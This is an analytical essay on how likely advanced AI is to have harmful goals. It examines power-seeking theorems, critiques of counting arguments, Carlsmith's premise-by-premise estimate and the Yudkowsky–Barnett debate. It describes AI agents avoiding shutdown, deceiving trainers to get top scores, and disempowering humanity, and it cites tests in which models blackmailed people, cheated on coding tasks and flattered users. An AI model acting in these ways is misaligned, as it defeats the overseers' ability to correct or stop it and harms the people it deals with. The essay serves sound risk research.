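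The critic also gave a biological example. Of all the possible strings of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. But it isn't hard for evolution to produce legs, because they are useful to animals that have to move around on land. He thinks nobody knows yet how hard it is to set up a selection process that makes sparing humanity useful in the same way.

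When the critic suggested that people shouldn't use a precise probability here, the commenter proposed a bet that would pay a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and cost one cent if it does. The bettor is assumed to be somewhere safe and to care only about the money. Anyone who accepts must have some probability in mind, but accepting shows only that they think the chance of survival is higher than about one in 100 billion. People can agree on many such bets and still have no good reason to choose between estimates of 10% and 90%.

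### When counting works

Counting possibilities gives reliable probabilities when something is known to sample them roughly evenly. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a one in a million chance of winning, because the organizers designed the draw to treat tickets alike, and anybody can check the past results. Similarly, air molecules in a sealed room move around so much that each spends about half its time in each half of the room. For 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all in the left half is 1 in 2^100, the same number as in Carlsmith's example. This is a real probability because the molecules' motion makes the arrangements about equally likely, but nothing comparable makes an AI's possible goals equally likely.

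Even if some goals are more likely to arise than others, researchers can still estimate how likely harmful goals are, provided they can defend the probabilities they assign without assuming the conclusion. For example, they could estimate how much of the parameter space each behavior occupies in small networks, then train thousands of these networks from random starting points. If the volumes predict how often each behavior appears, that is some reason to trust them for behaviors nobody has seen yet, though a weaker one for much larger models trained differently.

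Spreading probability evenly can also seem sensible without a lottery machine or measured weights. Carlsmith's example is a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. If you know nothing else, it would be strange to be 50% sure that one particular resident did it. But that judgment relies on a division that everybody accepts, with each person counted as one suspect, and the first real clue will replace it. Once a detective learns that the killer had a key to the house, the fact that most people in town have no key is no longer a reason to think the killer had none.

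Counting possible AI goals is most useful for measuring how strongly training must select for harmless ones. If there were a million harmful goals for each harmless one, training would have to make the average harmless goal more than a million times as likely as the average harmful one for a harmless outcome to be more likely than not. Reaching that ratio takes only about twenty steps if each step rules out half of the remaining harmful goals and none of the harmless ones.

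## Can theorems about most goals predict what an AI will do?

Theorems about most goals can predict what an AI will do only if the AI gets its goal by something like a random draw. They improve on informal counting arguments because they come with a defined set of goals, an exact meaning for "most", and a proof. The best-known ones, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), show that in many simplified environments, for most goals, an agent does best by avoiding shutdown. Some years later, Alex Turner turned against counting arguments. It remains open whether any real training process draws goals in the way these theorems count them.

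### What Turner and colleagues proved

The theorems are about agents in a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The model has a finite number of states. The agent's action in each state determines the next state, possibly with some chance involved. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how patient the agent is, since a reward *t* steps away counts γ^*t* times as much as the same reward now.

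Take a robot in a hallway that can either switch itself off or walk to a landing. From the landing it can enter the kitchen or the garage, and it stays forever wherever it ends up. If the robot is very patient, it will go to whichever of the three final states has the highest reward. Suppose those rewards are 5, 3 and 1 in some order:

| Off | Kitchen | Garage | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Switch off |
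| 5 | 1 | 3 | Switch off |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Kitchen |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | Garage |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Garage |

Switching off is best in one case out of three, and the same holds for any three different numbers.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking a reward function and counting the ways of permuting its numbers among the states. One action beats another on most reward functions if, whichever reward function they start with, it is better under at least as many permutations as the other is. The proofs swap rewards between states. Whenever switching off is best for the robot, exchanging the rewards of "off" and "kitchen" makes the kitchen best. So each permutation that makes switching off best is matched by one that makes going to the landing best. Other permutations make the garage best, and the robot also reaches the garage through the landing.

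They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with a formula:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The factor in front converts the total to an amount per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is off gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. A robot on the landing can choose the better of two rooms, and the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3.

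One theorem compares states. If everything the agent can do from state A has a counterpart among the things it can do from state B, then B has at least as much power as A for most reward functions. The other compares actions. Suppose two actions lead into separate parts of the environment that the agent cannot reach in any other way, and one part contains a copy of the other. Then, for most reward functions, the action that leads to the larger part is at least as likely to be optimal.

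In a related result, agents that maximize their average reward over the long run tend not to settle in any given state if they could settle in at least two others instead. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, so to avoid settling there it must avoid entering it at all. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck on a "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it best not to die right away, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

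The hallway robot also avoids the kitchen in two cases out of three, so this result doesn't depend on anything special about death or shutdown. The robot goes to the landing in more cases than it switches off because the landing leads to two final states and switching off is only one.

It is also not true by definition that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leaves three destinations open and another leaves only two of the same three. The first action gives more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal only a third of the time. In the other two thirds, the second action also leaves the best destination open, so the first would be a detour.

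Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, while real agents usually see only part of their surroundings and rarely act optimally. In a footnote, they add that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others, and they later note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, but they also write that agents that maximize average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The theorems support this forecast only if the permutations are about equally likely.

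### Adding harmless states

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad tests the reasoning by adding a region he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can move freely among Dreamland's states but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Suppose the hallway robot can also enter a Dreamland with 97 states. There are now 100 final states, and if rewards are assigned to them at random, the highest has a 97 in 100 chance of being in Dreamland. The kitchen, the garage and "off" each have a 1 in 100 chance of having it. The power of a robot at the entrance to Dreamland is 97/98, or about 0.99. The reasoning that implied the robot would avoid shutdown now implies that it will enter Dreamland and stay there forever.

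Hardly anyone would expect a real machine to behave this way. If engineers had trained the robot to clean kitchens, adding 97 ways to count sheep wouldn't give it 97 new chances to prefer counting sheep to cleaning. Thorstad uses the example to present defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept the prediction, developers can easily remove the threat by giving AIs a Dreamland and teaching them about it. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, and not much differently from being off, they give up the assumption that every state has its own equal chance of getting the top reward. The argument that AIs would avoid shutdown depended on that assumption.

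The second answer is surely right, and Thorstad has some sympathy for it. But it means that we can't predict anything from a count of states until somebody explains why those are the right states to count. "Off" is a single state in the model only because the modeler defined it that way. The modeler could have divided it by the day the robot switches off, or by where in the hallway it is standing. With eight versions of "off" and still only two rooms, switching off is best in eight cases out of ten.

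In an extreme version, each state includes a log of every command the robot has ever given its motors, including those that had no effect because it was off. If the same number of commands is always available, every state leads to an endlessly branching tree of later states, and all these trees have the same shape. With independent random rewards, a robot that is off then has exactly as much power as one that is on. Hardly any real goal concerns the entries in such a log, but that is a claim about which goals are likely, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed not to need such claims. Its results depend on how people divide states, just as the results of the principle of indifference depend on how they divide goals.

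### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad also objects that the theorem supports the wrong premise. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest of his three versions of instrumental convergence, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A theorem about shutdown helps at a later step, in answering the objection that people could just switch off an AI that was trying to take over. It gives a reason to think the AI would resist, but much less reason to think it would try to take over.

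Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else in the environment. Thorstad considers two arguments from the theorems to this conclusion and finds both incomplete. The first is that an agent might take resources to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. But getting rid of people could also close options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with, and an agent can value options without being willing to give up everything else for them. The second is that the theorems are already about power. But in Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent has power if it is well placed to get what it wants, whatever that is, so an agent that wants to help humanity or save the whales will also seek it. The robot on the landing has more of this power than a robot that is off, though neither has any power over people.

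Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. This agent will shut itself down, although it would go to one of the rooms if a state there had the value of 3 instead. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have had those other values.

For people, the permutations of a set of values often aren't equally likely. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who is mildly pleased to rob her and appalled at the thought of helping. A different upbringing might conceivably have made him like that, but the two outcomes weren't equally likely. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 to his options, the share of permutations that rank a crime highest rises from one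 half to three quarters, but he is no more likely to harm the old lady.

This seems to be the most damaging of Thorstad's objections, because it would apply even if everyone agreed on how to count states and what counts as power. He also suggests that a superintelligence with imperfect training and an imperfect capacity for moral learning would still reliably conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. Perhaps it would, but whether training makes an AI care about that conclusion is an empirical question.

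He concludes that people who predict power-seeking should specify which kind of power they mean and how an AI's pursuit of it would lead to catastrophe. Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", he argues that they should also stop hoping to derive the danger from almost no assumptions about AI. Predicting what a particular agent will do from what most reward functions favor requires assumptions about how developers build the agent, how well it can learn values, and what environment it learns them in.

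### What if an AI's desires really were random?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, the assumption that Thorstad argues against, and finds that surprisingly little follows about disaster.

He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, based on how much she desires it. Her desires are random in three respects. We have no reason to expect any one world to satisfy her more than another. For any given world, her number is as likely to be some amount above the average as the same amount below it. And knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes the others. Sia is also rational, so she picks the act with the highest expected value.

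In a one-off decision between two acts, these assumptions make Sia equally likely to choose either, even if one would bring her money, knowledge or a longer life. But Gallow finds three biases when there are more acts to choose from or further decisions to come.

She tends to choose acts that leave less up to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several worlds, and averages are seldom extreme, while the best act on a list usually has an extreme value. If our uncertainty about each of her numbers follows the same bell curve, the spread of an act's possible values is proportional to

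√(p₁² + p₂² + … )

where the *p*'s are the probabilities of the worlds the act might lead to. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two worlds. Given one certain act and two such coin tosses with different possible results, Sia would take the certain act about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32% of the time. So the bias is small, and Gallow doubts that it favors anything on Bostrom's list. Making herself smarter would leave a lot up to chance, because she can't foresee what she would then choose. A plan to wipe out humanity might too, since its outcome could depend on how people respond.

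She also tends to preserve her desires, which *is* on Bostrom's list. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. There are three possible results, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If each result is equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires two times out of three. Gallow expects something similar in many other decisions, though not all. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a coauthor, disputes the more general idea that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

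Finally, she tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If a different prize is offered on each of five days, and taking one ends the game, she will wait on the first day in four cases out of five. The same arithmetic explains why the hallway robot tended not to switch itself off, so Gallow partly agrees with Turner and colleagues here. But he denies that this is a bias toward survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible choices, so if her desires are random, she will usually prefer to play.

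Gallow distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote herself to gardening, and still be very unlikely to do either. He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe as the default outcome "at best weakly", and that people should study what desires future AIs will actually have.

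Skeptics should be careful about citing Gallow's negative results as evidence that AI is safe. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that what matters is whether power would help future systems achieve the goals they actually have, and that human intentions and training will constrain those goals. They apply this point to both Gallow's results and the arguments he criticizes, because both rely on desires that nobody expects a trained AI to have. They ask anyone who thinks future goals will be essentially arbitrary to explain why more clearly.

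In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He also assumes random goals, with no outcome favored in advance, but doesn't require the agent to collect rewards step by step in a particular kind of environment. He proves that power, on several definitions, is useful for most goals. But he also proves that many decisions involve options that nobody can rank by power without knowing something about the agent's goals, so the result can't be used to predict what the agent will do in those cases.

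Tarsney thinks predictions are more promising for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A simple example suggests why. Suppose an agent can choose between a position from which it could bring about any of 1,000 outcomes and one that guarantees a particular one of them. If its goals are random, the powerful position is strictly better in 999 cases out of 1,000. Agents more usually choose between two limited positions, each of which might allow things that the other doesn't. The 999-in-1,000 figure also depends on taking power requiring no sacrifice and being certain to succeed, and on the agent having no objection to doing it.

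### Do the theorems apply to trained agents?

Later theorems remove some of the original restrictions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agent need not be optimal, as long as its decision procedure is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing what it aims at can redirect its choices in enough different ways. A robot that heads for the most rewarding room but sometimes takes a wrong turn could qualify. This answers the objection that no real AI is a perfect maximizer. But the conclusion is still about most targets, so predicting what a particular AI will do also requires an assumption about which target it is likely to have.

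Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns some goal in training, which may differ from the reward its developers used. What they call the training-compatible goal set contains every goal that would have made the agent act as it did in training. For the AI that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, for example, the set includes both "get the coin" and "get to the end".

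Now suppose the agent faces a new situation in which it can shut down or do something else, and it never encountered any of the states reachable from there during training. The rewards a goal assigns to those states did not affect the agent's behavior in training, so permuting them always gives another goal in the set. One can then count, as before, how many goals favor each option.

Suppose shutting down is best under some goal in the set. If we swap the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent could keep revisiting, the agent could collect the higher reward repeatedly, whereas in this model shutdown gives its reward only once. So if the agent is patient enough, shutdown is no longer best. If there are *n* such states, avoiding shutdown is best under at least *n* of every *n* + 1 goals, which is at least 90% when *n* is nine.

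Krakovna and Kramar's argument is better than one about all possible goals. Critics often reply to counting arguments that training doesn't draw goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar show how training could work perfectly on every example and still not determine what the agent will do in a new situation, as happened in the coin game.

But they also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, which is one of the simplifications they would like others to relax. The coin game suggests that this assumption is wrong. The compatible set includes a huge number of patchwork goals, such as one that rewards the agent for standing under the third ledge in one new level and for falling into a pit in the next. A goal drawn at random would probably be one of these, and the AI's behavior in new levels would look haphazard. Instead, the AI ran competently to the end, following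 a simple rule that had carried over from training. It was the wrong rule, so the experiment doesn't prove that trained AIs are safe. But forecasting whether an AI will resist shutdown requires knowing which simple rules tend to carry over, and the fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) doesn't help with that.

The Dreamland problem also applies here. Adding harmless states that the agent can revisit raises *n*, and doing anything other than shutting down, even counting sheep, counts as "avoiding shutdown".

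### What the theorems do refute

An AI can resist shutdown without a survival instinct or a wish to do harm. If the kitchen is worth 5 to the hallway robot and being off is worth 1, the robot will avoid switching itself off, although it places no value on its own survival and has no wish to harm anybody. Turner and colleagues were partly answering researchers who thought that fears of power-seeking AI come from reading human instincts into machines. One version of that view, that an AI would resist shutdown only if somebody gave it such an instinct or wish, is false as a claim about all possible AIs.

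Joseph Carlsmith makes the same point without mathematics in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He explains that the argument depends on how useful power is, not on any likeness between AIs and humans.

A single example is enough for the refutation, but the theorem also shows that such examples are common, at least within these models. An agent in the models needs a fairly specific reward function to prefer shutdown. Anyone who thought an AI would need a very peculiar goal to prefer staying on therefore has good reason to take the danger more seriously. How much more depends on how closely trained AIs resemble the models, and on how hard developers try to make their AIs accept shutdown.

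### What Turner thinks of his theorems now

Turner has changed his mind about what his results are useful for. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he took them to suggest that designing an AI to maximize over outcomes was an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the kind of alignment people want from a very powerful AI. Such an AI considers everything it could bring about and picks whatever scores highest under the rule its designers gave it.

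In 2024, he dismissed both of his papers on the subject as irrelevant counting arguments. He also had a more basic objection to the theorems, which describe agents that act optimally for a reward function. He argues that in modern training, reward is a signal that controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. Developers use it to shape behavior, but that doesn't mean the finished AI will try to maximize it. He thinks the field adopted the idea of AI as a reward maximizer without good evidence, and he regrets that it led him to spend thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems.

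He still worries about AI, for reasons that don't depend on what most reward functions favor. He worries that people will turn AIs into autonomous agents and set them to work on large projects, that competition will push companies to automate important decisions, and that governments will misuse the technology.

His complaint about reward is a stronger objection to the original theorem than to Krakovna and Kramar's version, because they allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward. His complaint about counting applies to both.

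## What can facts about how AI is built say about likelihood?

Facts about how developers train, test and release AI are the main evidence on how likely AI is to have harmful goals, because these activities determine which possible AIs people end up with. The facts so far give good reason to reject near-certainty that AI will or won't have such goals, but informed people can still use them to defend estimates that differ tenfold.

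Testing can greatly change how likely a released model is to have a harmful goal, even if the training and the possible goals stay the same. Suppose that 30% of the models a company trains have a harmful goal, and that it releases every model that passes its tests. If the tests catch 90% of the harmful models and never fail a harmless one, about 4% of the released models are harmful. If the tests catch only 20%, because most harmful models behave well while testers are watching, about 26% are.

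### Do abilities and goals arrive together?

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Garfinkel wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, partly because of how people build AI. He accepts the orthogonality thesis, so he agrees that a brilliant machine could in principle have no goal except making paperclips. But he denies that making a system capable and giving it goals are separate processes. If they were separate, engineers could finish a brilliant machine and only then discover that they had failed to give it decent goals.

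His simplest example is a thermostat. A thermostat improves only by getting better at keeping a room at the temperature people want, so engineers never have an excellent thermostat that still lacks its goal. Similarly, rewarding a chess program for winning both improves its play and strengthens its tendency to choose winning moves. Engineers could instead reward it for losing, and it would become very good at losing. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that such a program wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent. So orthogonality holds for chess programs, even though they acquire their skill and goal together.

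Cleaning a house is harder because nobody can write down everything people want from a cleaner. A robot rewarded only for removing dust might smash a vase to reach the dust behind it. But its developers would notice this long before the robot was superintelligent, and they couldn't sell it. To make a robot that cleans houses well, they would first have to teach it what people care about. On this view, the difficulty of specifying goals delays capable robots rather than producing ones with terrible goals.

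If Garfinkel is right, good goals and high ability will tend to go together in the AIs people build, even though every combination is possible. The usual reply is that abilities may still improve faster than alignment. In a 2022 talk, Carlsmith gave the example of an AI whose trainers score its behavior out of ten. High scores are a decent sign of good behavior while the trainers understand what the AI is doing. A much more capable AI could get a ten by deceiving the trainers or, in an extreme case, by grabbing someone's arm and using it to press the button that enters the score. High scores would then stop being a sign of good behavior at a level of ability that nobody had tested.

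Garfinkel's argument seems right about faults that people notice but weaker about faults they don't. A thermostat can't hide a fault by persuading people that a cold room is warm, whereas general-purpose AIs learn skills, such as persuasion and programming, that they can use in situations their trainers never scored. Garfinkel still called AI safety a high priority, so he evidently didn't think that a gap in the classic argument made the risk negligible.

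### A probability for each step

Carlsmith's 2021 report makes an explicit likelihood argument. It gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming that the earlier premises are true. The premises concern AI agents that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, and that can make plans and understand how power would help them.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that all premises so far hold |
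|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such agents at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build agents that won't seek power in unintended ways than agents that will but still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
| Some released agents do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
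| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Facts about training matter most for the third premise. Carlsmith thinks it would be very difficult to build an agent that never seeks power under any circumstances. But developers need only an agent that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets, and he thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve this. He also expects ordinary tests to reveal many faults. However, an agent might deceive the testers, or a company might release it despite the risk because a competitor is about to release its own.

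The fourth and fifth premises are mostly about how people respond. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first and give some warning. Damage of $1 trillion, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, would still be far less severe than humanity losing control of its future.

Carlsmith calls his numbers subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Changing one premise could have done this, since raising the third from 40% to 80% doubles the total. A reader in 2026 who thinks the first two premises have already come true can set both to 100% and keep Carlsmith's other four numbers. The total then doubles to about 10%, without any new evidence that AIs will seek power.

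Thought experiments are little help in estimating the first two premises, which depend on technology and markets. They can show how the third, fourth and fifth could come true, and give a reason not to assign any of them a probability of zero, but supporting the estimates of 40% and 65% takes evidence about training, companies and governments. Thought experiments help most with the sixth premise, because it is partly about what would make a future bad. A universe of paperclips with nobody left to use them is a clear example of a future that has lost nearly all its value. The probability of the sixth premise still depends on what the AIs in charge would want.

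In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah reports that he ran the same calculation with his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then raised it to about 4% because he thought his probability for the fourth premise was too low. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both men belong to the same small field. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being worried about it, and that this probably affects his judgment in ways he can't fully correct.

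Splitting a risk into steps can also distort the estimate. Someone reluctant to go above 80% for any premise will give ten near-certain premises a combined probability of only 11%. To check for this, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check because he was already used to his first set of numbers. He also treats his total as a lower bound because catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for that.

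*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a broader complaint that Carlsmith's steps lead readers to ask how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when they should ask how it would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching such a state also takes several steps, and each of them could fail. This doesn't show that 5% is too low, but it is a good reason to also estimate how likely those steps are to succeed.

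### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), do start from the other end. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Some of them do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

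Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. So the probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With a 90% chance each, it is 0.01%, and with a 10% chance each, it is about 66%.

Cappelen and colleagues think that people who aren't worried should have to explain which of these stories they expect. This is useful because it shows how confident an optimist has to be. To put the risk at 5% or less, someone who is 80% sure that barriers or bans will hold must also be at least 75% sure that good goals or oversight would save humanity if they fail. But the stories don't provide such percentages, and neither did Carlsmith's premises.

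The 6.25% figure also doesn't confirm Carlsmith's 5%. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070 and covers only AIs that seek power against people's wishes. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, include terrorists who misuse AI, and count near-extinction and a severe loss of human autonomy as destruction. The longer period could matter a great deal, because they worry that new AI abilities will repeatedly get ahead of safety methods for a while, and even a small risk adds up if it keeps returning. For example, a constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 63% over a thousand years. If the risk falls as people learn, which it might, the total would be much smaller.

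Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the four protections depend on one another. The best way to oversee powerful AIs will probably involve other AIs. If developers can't give AIs good goals, they can't trust the overseers either, so oversight is likely to fail in exactly the cases where people need it. Suppose that oversight has a 50% chance of working overall, and that half of this comes from methods that use well-behaved AIs. Once good goals have failed, Grossi says, only the other half remains, so oversight has a 25% chance. The risk of destruction is then

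0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%

which is half as high again as 6.25%. Splitting oversight into three kinds of method, one of which depends on a ban, gives 10.4%.

This is a reason not to assume a 50% chance that oversight works without considering what the failure of the earlier protections would mean. It isn't an error in the formula, which already uses the probability that oversight works given that those protections have failed. Grossi treats the kinds of oversight as equally likely, so his numbers depend on how he divides them. He partly acknowledges this by calling the principle of indifference controversial.

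Grossi also considers survival stories that nobody has thought of. Giving all of them together a 50% chance halves the original 6.25% risk to about 3.1%. But if there are four such stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. He concludes that there is no sensible number for them, and so probably none for the overall risk either. That goes a bit far, because people often have to allow for the unexpected when they make estimates. But his example does show that a figure such as 6.25% depends on the list of stories being complete.

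The protections can also interfere with each other. Grossi imagines a frightening accident that leads to cuts in AI research, after which a powerful AI appears anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then know less about how to control it than if research had continued. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents cut off the funding that might have produced safer reactors. Giving each protection a single chance of success leaves this out, because trying for a ban would change the chances of the others.

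### Will training produce alien goals?

Most of these estimates depend on what training does to an AI's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones. They also argue that these AIs, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

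Yudkowsky and Soares draw their main analogy from evolution. Natural selection favored organisms that passed on their genes, but it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. Someone who knew only what evolution selected for would have had trouble predicting either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similarly loose connection between what developers reward and what an AI ends up wanting. They describe its mature preferences as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

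Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the book replaces evidence with parables. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by noting that their critics think its work will destroy the world. They argue that evolution is a poor guide to AI training because evolution can change only an organism's genes, which don't record what it learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They compare training to a person's upbringing. Someone raised in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

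The evolution example shows that a process which selects for one thing can produce agents that want something else. As evidence about likelihood, though, it is a single case, and Barnett and colleagues point out an important difference, which is that developers have direct control over every connection in an AI. That control doesn't guarantee the right goal either, since the AI that learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin was trained this way. The comparison with upbringing also has a weakness, because children bring inborn human dispositions to what their culture teaches them, and an AI doesn't.

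Yudkowsky and Soares cite some real cases in an online appendix. Models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users excessively and encouraged delusions, and one, Grok, praised Hitler. They say this is what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behavior is rare and recognizably human. Barnett and colleagues seem right that the list is poor evidence for anything alien. The list also includes only failures, so it can't show how often AIs fail. But human motives aren't necessarily safe, and a commenter on the essay pointed out that a single superintelligent human could also be a disaster.

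Barnett and colleagues think the better evidence is the millions of conversations people have with AIs every day, in which hardly anybody catches an AI plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that friendly talk reveals little about an AI's goals, because developers train the AI until it talks that way. Suppose a chatbot would be friendly with probability 0.99 if its goals were good and 0.9 if they were alien. Its friendliness would then raise the odds that its goals are good by only a tenth.

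According to Barnett and colleagues, one could dismiss anybody's good behavior this way. For example, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office. But people already know that coworkers very rarely poison anyone, so they don't need the cookies as evidence that the coworker is harmless. There is no such track record for superintelligent AI. Weak evidence therefore leaves both sides with whatever credence they started from, and Yudkowsky and Soares still need a reason to start with a high credence in alien goals. Part of their reason is that "most possible goals" behind friendly role-play would have terrible results if an AI pursued them hard. This counting argument needs a premise about which of those goals training favors.

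The essay's title charges that the theory makes no predictions anyone could test before it is too late. Defenders answer that some dangerous behavior can't appear until AIs are much more capable. They add that behavior from today's models can't support the optimists either if optimists and pessimists both expect it. Both replies are fair, and an untestable claim may still be true, but without a test it is hard to see what could justify giving it a probability close to 1.

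The optimists make an untested forecast too. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe as they made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this stops working once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because safety methods then have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues respond that AIs will pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. People will have many chances to learn if that stage lasts years and the AIs' faults are visible, but experience with earlier models will be a much worse guide if the stage is short or AIs behave differently afterward.

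### A weaker argument from observed behavior

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects both extremes. The first is the view that AIs can't turn on people because developers train them to follow instructions. He thinks observation has already refuted it, since AI systems have shown deception, blackmail, cheating and much else that nobody asked for.

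Amodei then considers the argument that training makes catastrophe inevitable. On this view, an AI that practices a great variety of tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will then seek power in the real world. Amodei objects that this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems greatly underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. The argument also depends on an AI pursuing one narrow goal single-mindedly. He says Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among these.

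As with Thorstad's bank example, having many motives makes an AI safer only if some of them concern people. Inheriting humanlike motives would therefore help, though models may inherit bad ones too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei's essay doesn't engage with the pessimists' actual arguments and dismisses some of them as "quasi-religious". Amodei also sells the technology he is judging, which gives him unusual access to evidence and an incentive to believe that people can build it safely.

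Amodei still argues, more modestly, that training produces many strange behaviors, that some of them will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. For instance, an AI might learn to rebel from science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to eliminate everyone else. He considers misalignment a real risk with "a measurable probability", but denies that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

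This is a better basis for a forecast than the paperclip maximizer because it starts from what real models have done. The examples of rebellion and video games are still only possibilities, and "some" could mean half or one in a million. Amodei doesn't give a number, and early in the essay he says nothing in it is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood".

### From "it happens" to "how often"

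Researchers can measure the frequency of some misbehavior directly. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes an early measurement of a frequency, from 1662, when the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check his figure by redoing the sums, but no one can check a probability that AI will destroy humanity that way.

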